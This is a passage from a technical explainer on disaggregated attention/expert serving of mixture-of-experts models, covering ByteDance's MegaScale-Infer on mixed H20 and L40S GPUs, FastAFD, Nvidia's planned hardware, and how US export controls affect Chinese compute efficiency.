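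For Qwen3 at 16K, the first two factors multiply to 1.28, and the best deployment had 11 attention nodes and one expert node. The speedup is therefore 1.28 × 11/12 = 1.17, which matches the measurement. With r attention nodes per expert node, the product of the first two factors must exceed 1 + 1/r for any net speedup. The combined gain must therefore be more than 9% at a ratio of 11 to 1, and more than 20% at 5 to 1.

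Qwen3 benefits because its experts take a long time to compute, which leaves much work to overlap. MiniMax-M2.5's experts take little time, and the overhead roughly cancels the small gains. Qwen3.5 fits 1.4 to 1.6 times as many requests on each attention GPU, but its decoding step is slower than vLLM's. Longer contexts let one expert node serve more attention nodes for the other two models but not for Qwen3.5, because most of its layers use a form of attention that takes no longer as the context grows, and its advantage is gone at a context length of 16K.

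Two of ByteDance's design choices didn't carry over to this rack. FastAFD works best with two micro-batches instead of three, because the links are fast and every extra micro-batch makes the attention GPUs repeat some of their matrix work. It also lets the GPUs control communication, because a layer takes only a few hundred microseconds on this hardware and waiting for a CPU would use up a noticeable part of that time. The drawback is that communication occupies 24 streaming multiprocessors on each attention GPU.

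An operator can estimate the gain before building anything. Fu and colleagues predicted FastAFD's throughput from hardware specifications and a profile of colocated vLLM, with an average error of 2.9% for ratios up to the best one. The ratio their model recommended was the best in seven of nine standard workloads and one step away from the best in the other two. Operators can also try AFD with a plugin that vLLM (2026) announced in July, but its developers call it experimental and say it needs more large-scale testing on different hardware.

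### Experts on a different kind of chip

Speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together, favors AFD. In FastAFD's test, the main model checked four tokens per request at each step. Attention could read each KV cache once for all four, but the experts had four times as many tokens to process. With more expert work to overlap, MiniMax-M2.5's ratio rose from parity to as much as 1.08. However, separation also required more expert GPUs, and no model's ratio exceeded 1.13.

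Nvidia plans to take the experts off the GPUs. Its Vera Rubin platform runs attention on Rubin GPUs and experts on Groq 3 LPX accelerators, which keep weights in very fast on-chip memory. Fu and colleagues project that this could raise the speedup over wide EP to as much as 2.48 times with speculative decoding. Nvidia, which has an obvious interest in the result, supported their work and provided the rack for all the experiments. Its involvement is no reason to distrust the measurements, which are modest, but the 2.48 figure is a projection for an ideal case. It assumes that the experts take no time, and it divides the output by the number of GPUs without counting the LPX chips.

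LPX chips would need a lot of power to hold a large model's experts. *Should You Split Decode?* (Hadidi, 2026) lists a tray of eight LPX chips with 4 gibibytes of memory in total and an estimated power rating of 3 kilowatts. Qiu and colleagues calculate that Qwen3-235B's expert weights take up 211.5 gibibytes, so they would fill 53 trays with a combined estimated rating of 159 kilowatts. By Hadidi's figures, 72 Rubin GPUs are rated at about 130 kilowatts.

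The simulations in *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) are more favorable to mixed hardware. Splitting attention from the experts (AFD) beat separating only prefill from decoding, but only when attention and the experts could run on different types of device. Hadidi made the same comparison for four kinds of future model and four classes of chip, including classes based on Rubin and LPX. The chips and pool sizes were chosen separately for each design, within the same power budget. Hadidi found that AFD had no robust advantage in requests served on time per kilowatt. Its largest lead came from an extra prefill replica that fit within the power budget, and decoding was no more efficient.

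## Choosing the chips, and what the choice shows about Chinese compute efficiency

An operator who buys one kind of GPU for both pools pays for arithmetic capacity that attention can't use and memory bandwidth that the experts don't need. MegaScale-Infer can use a different chip for each pool, which produces its largest savings in production.

### Memory from one chip, arithmetic from another

Zhu and colleagues compare five Nvidia GPUs, with prices shown relative to the L20, the cheapest. The last column gives the F/B threshold introduced earlier, calculated from each chip's specifications.

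| GPU | Price | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth per unit of price (GB/s) | Trillion operations per second per unit of price | Tokens to fill the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L20 | 1.00 | 48 | 864 | 119.5 | 138 |
| L40S | 1.08 | 48 | 800 | 335.2 | 419 |
| H20 | 1.85 | 96 | 2,214 | 80.0 | 36 |
| A800 | 2.26 | 80 | 902 | 138.1 | 153 |
| H800 | 5.28 | 80 | 650 | 187.3 | 288 |

For the same price, the H20 offers 3.4 times the H800's memory bandwidth, and the L40S offers 1.8 times the H800's arithmetic speed. ByteDance therefore uses H20s for attention and L40S cards for the experts.

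The L40S is good value only if it gets enough tokens. Each Mixtral expert would need 419 tokens, which takes 419 × 8/2 = 1,676 requests in every micro-batch. A large pool of attention GPUs can supply that many. For Kimi K3, the same calculation gives about 23,500 requests per micro-batch, although storing the weights in fewer bytes would lower the number.

The H20 has the opposite problem, because its arithmetic units are fully occupied at only 36 tokens per expert, or 144 requests for Mixtral, and then limit throughput. The original argument for MegaScale-Infer, that experts leave expensive arithmetic units idle, hardly applies to this chip. The better reason to move the experts off H20s is that other chips do arithmetic more cheaply.

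### Results on the mixed cluster

ByteDance tested the combination with the same three models as before. Neither vLLM nor TensorRT-LLM can mix GPU types, so ByteDance ran each system on H20s and L40S cards separately, and both did better on H20s. The L40S has too little memory to hold any of the models on one server, and its links to other GPUs are slow.

MegaScale-Infer's decoding throughput per unit cost was up to 1.86 times that of TensorRT-LLM on H20 GPUs and up to 3.24 times that of vLLM on H20 GPUs, with about the same time between tokens. With prefill included, the gain was up to 1.66 times, compared with at most 1.18 times on identical GPUs. Prefill is mostly arithmetic, so it also benefits from the cheaper L40S.

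The combination also saves power. Zhu and colleagues list a maximum power of 500 watts for the H20 and 350 watts for the L40S. By those figures, the L40S does about 3.5 times as much arithmetic per watt as the H20, while the H20 reads about 3.3 times as much memory per watt as the L40S. Throughput per unit of power was up to 1.80 times the baseline's for decoding and up to 1.72 times with prefill included.

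A rough calculation shows how much of the 1.86 could come from chip prices. Suppose the experts take a share x of the decoding time when everything runs on H20s. Moving them to L40S cards cuts the cost of that share to 80/335.2, or about 24%, so

gain = 1/((1 − x) + 0.24x).

A gain of 1.86 requires x to be about 0.61. This is a rough estimate, because it assumes that the experts run at full speed on both chips and that the network adds no delay. But 61% is a plausible share, so cheaper arithmetic alone could explain the gain. ByteDance didn't publish a test of MegaScale-Infer on H20s only, which would have separated the effect of the chips from the effect of the software.

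The result also depends on the prices, and Zhu and colleagues don't explain where or when they obtained them. Modest price changes wouldn't alter the choice for attention, because the H800 would match the H20's bandwidth per unit of price only if its price fell from 5.28 to 1.55. For the experts, the H800's price would have to fall to 2.95 for it to match the L40S's compute per unit of price.

### Nearly 10,000 GPUs in production

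ByteDance runs MegaScale-Infer in its own services on nearly 10,000 GPUs. According to Zhu and colleagues, serving the same traffic on mixed hardware costs 33–50% less, depending on the workload.

This saving is the most important number in the paper for anyone interested in computing supply, but it is also the hardest to check. The figure is ByteDance's own, and the paper doesn't describe the system that MegaScale-Infer replaced, the chips that system used or the models involved. If the old system resembled TensorRT-LLM on H20s, the saving would be consistent with the test results. If it was less efficient, ordinary software improvements could account for part of the saving.

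### Which of these chips China could buy

MegaScale-Infer bases its choice of chips on cost and doesn't mention export controls, though US rules have at some point restricted four of the five chips in its table.

In October 2022, the US restricted sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China. Those limits depended partly on the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which have slower links. Nvidia told investors that new rules in October 2023 also covered the A800, H800 and L40S. It then designed the H20 and L20 for Chinese customers. The 2023 rules limited arithmetic performance but not memory bandwidth, which explains the H20's unusual combination of fast memory and slow arithmetic.

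On 9 April 2025, six days after the first version of the MegaScale-Infer paper appeared, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China as well. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess H20 stock and purchase commitments, according to Game Industry Library's summary of its filings. The government granted some H20 licenses that August.

The US loosened its rules for direct chip sales to China in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control agency, had presumed that it would deny licenses for advanced chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips, under several conditions. For example, the product must already be on sale in the US, and shipments to China may not exceed half of those to US customers.

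All five chips in ByteDance's table fall below the new performance limits. But Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 for China, so they seem to fail the conditions about US sales. The L40S is an ordinary product in the US, so it could qualify.

Washington's permission has not been enough to restore supply. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported in May 2026 that Beijing had not yet allowed Chinese companies to import the H200. In its August outlook for the following quarter, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data center computing chips in China.

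Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced restrictions on this in November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers have needed a license for advanced chips since 19 November if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule applies worldwide, and data centers that already provide such computing power have 90 days to obtain a license.

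The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million. This is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand, so an H800 counts as 989 × 16 = 15,824. About 760 H800s reach the threshold, less than a tenth of the number of GPUs in ByteDance's MegaScale-Infer cluster.

### Related systems from ByteDance and other Chinese companies

ByteDance had worked on efficiency at large scale before MegaScale-Infer. Its 2024 MegaScale paper described training a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs at 55.2% of their peak arithmetic speed, 1.34 times the efficiency of Megatron-LM, Nvidia's widely used training software. Training at the same speed with Megatron-LM would have taken roughly 4,200 more GPUs. MegaScale-MoE, from 2025, applied similar methods to training a 352-billion-parameter MoE model on 1,440 GPUs and reported 1.88 times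 Megatron-LM's efficiency. Gains at this scale give a company good reason to write its own software whether or not it can buy more chips.

StepFun, another Chinese developer, went further than ByteDance by designing a model for AFD. Its Step-3, released in 2025, uses a form of attention that reads less memory per token. StepFun reported up to 4,039 tokens per second per GPU on Nvidia's Hopper generation, compared with 2,324 for DeepSeek-V3 under the same 50-millisecond latency limit. The models differ, so the comparison reflects both the model and the serving system.

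Huawei used wide EP instead. In 2025, it described serving DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix384, which connects 384 of its Ascend chips through a fast internal network. It spread the experts over as many as 320 processors and reported 1,943 tokens per second per chip in decoding. DeepSeek's *open infra index* gives 14,800 output tokens per second for an eight-GPU H800 server in its production service, or 1,850 per GPU. The workloads differed, but the figures suggest that good software can make Chinese chips useful for serving large MoE models.

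DeepSeek has since released DeepInfer, the software behind its own services. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) dates the release to 20 October. In *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026), the state-run newspaper Global Times relays DeepSeek's statement that one cluster processes 155 trillion tokens a day. This figure shows the size of the service, but measuring its efficiency would also require the number of chips.

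### Can software make up for missing chips?

Some see systems like MegaScale-Infer as a way for Chinese companies to partly offset restricted hardware. The best evidence for this view is the H20, a chip that US rules deliberately kept weak. It does arithmetic only 15% as fast as the H800 but reads memory 19% faster. MegaScale-Infer gets good value from the H20 by using it for the part of the model where slow arithmetic matters least.

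However, the design needs a second chip that provides a lot of arithmetic per dollar, and the L40S has been under US restrictions since 2023. ByteDance may have bought its cards earlier or installed them abroad, but doesn't explain this in the paper. Without the L40S, it could have paired the H20 with the L20, which provides only about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the H20, compared with 4.2 times for the L40S. With the same 61% share for the experts, the rough calculation above gives a gain of 1.25 instead of 1.86. How well software can work around a weak chip therefore depends on which other chips are available.

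The opposing view is that companies everywhere find such savings once they operate at sufficient scale, and that publication soon spreads the methods. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a related argument about training in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that DeepSeek's low costs were in line with an industry-wide trend and that export controls still mattered. Amodei is not neutral, since he favors the controls and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, but the history of serving software supports the claim that publication spreads these methods.

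A published method gives Chinese companies no lasting advantage over competitors who can use it on better chips. DeepSeek published an overview of its serving system around the start of March 2025. By 5 May, the developers of SGLang, an open-source serving program, had reproduced its performance on 96 H100s. SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second on each eight-GPU server. AFD has also spread to vLLM's plugin, FastAFD in California and Nvidia's plans for mixed hardware.

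The paper's acknowledgments list Chinese state research grants as partial support, including money from the National Natural Science Foundation and a national research program. University researchers in China commonly receive such grants, and many of the authors worked at ByteDance. The grants are not evidence that the state directed the project or that its purpose was to get around export controls.

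ByteDance's spending shows that it treats efficient software as an addition to new hardware, not a replacement for it. Feng reports that the company raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to more than 200 billion yuan, about $30 billion, at least 25% above an earlier plan for AI spending. One source attributed the increase to ByteDance's growing commitment to AI and to higher memory prices. Software could still be offsetting restrictions even as spending rises, since cheaper answers can encourage more use.

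Demand has also grown much faster than a saving of this size could offset. ByteDance's cloud business said its Doubao models processed 16.4 trillion tokens a day in May 2025, 137 times as many as a year earlier. At that rate, traffic doubled in less than two months, so halving the cost of serving would have offset less than two months of growth.

The shortage is also large. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of these workstation cards, mainly to serve models. One source said Nvidia might deliver only 5–10% of the order. At that rate, software that doubled each card's output would give the companies the equivalent of only 10–20% of what they ordered. Buyers may have inflated their orders because they expected a shortage, but the gap would remain wide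 even if they needed only half as many cards. Export controls are only part of the cause, because Nvidia has limited manufacturing capacity and wants to use much of it for its newer data center chips.

The November rule on renting chips abroad has made the problem worse. According to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, the three companies are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers. ByteDance plans to spend more on chips of its own design and to keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon. But Chinese factories can't meet demand, and the sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China."

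ByteDance would also lose some of its software advantage by moving to Chinese chips. The M2N library relies partly on Nvidia functions, which ByteDance would have to replace for Huawei's chips or its own. The basic design can work on other chips, as Meituan's deployment on Ascend cards showed, but ByteDance would have to measure the gains again on each new chip.
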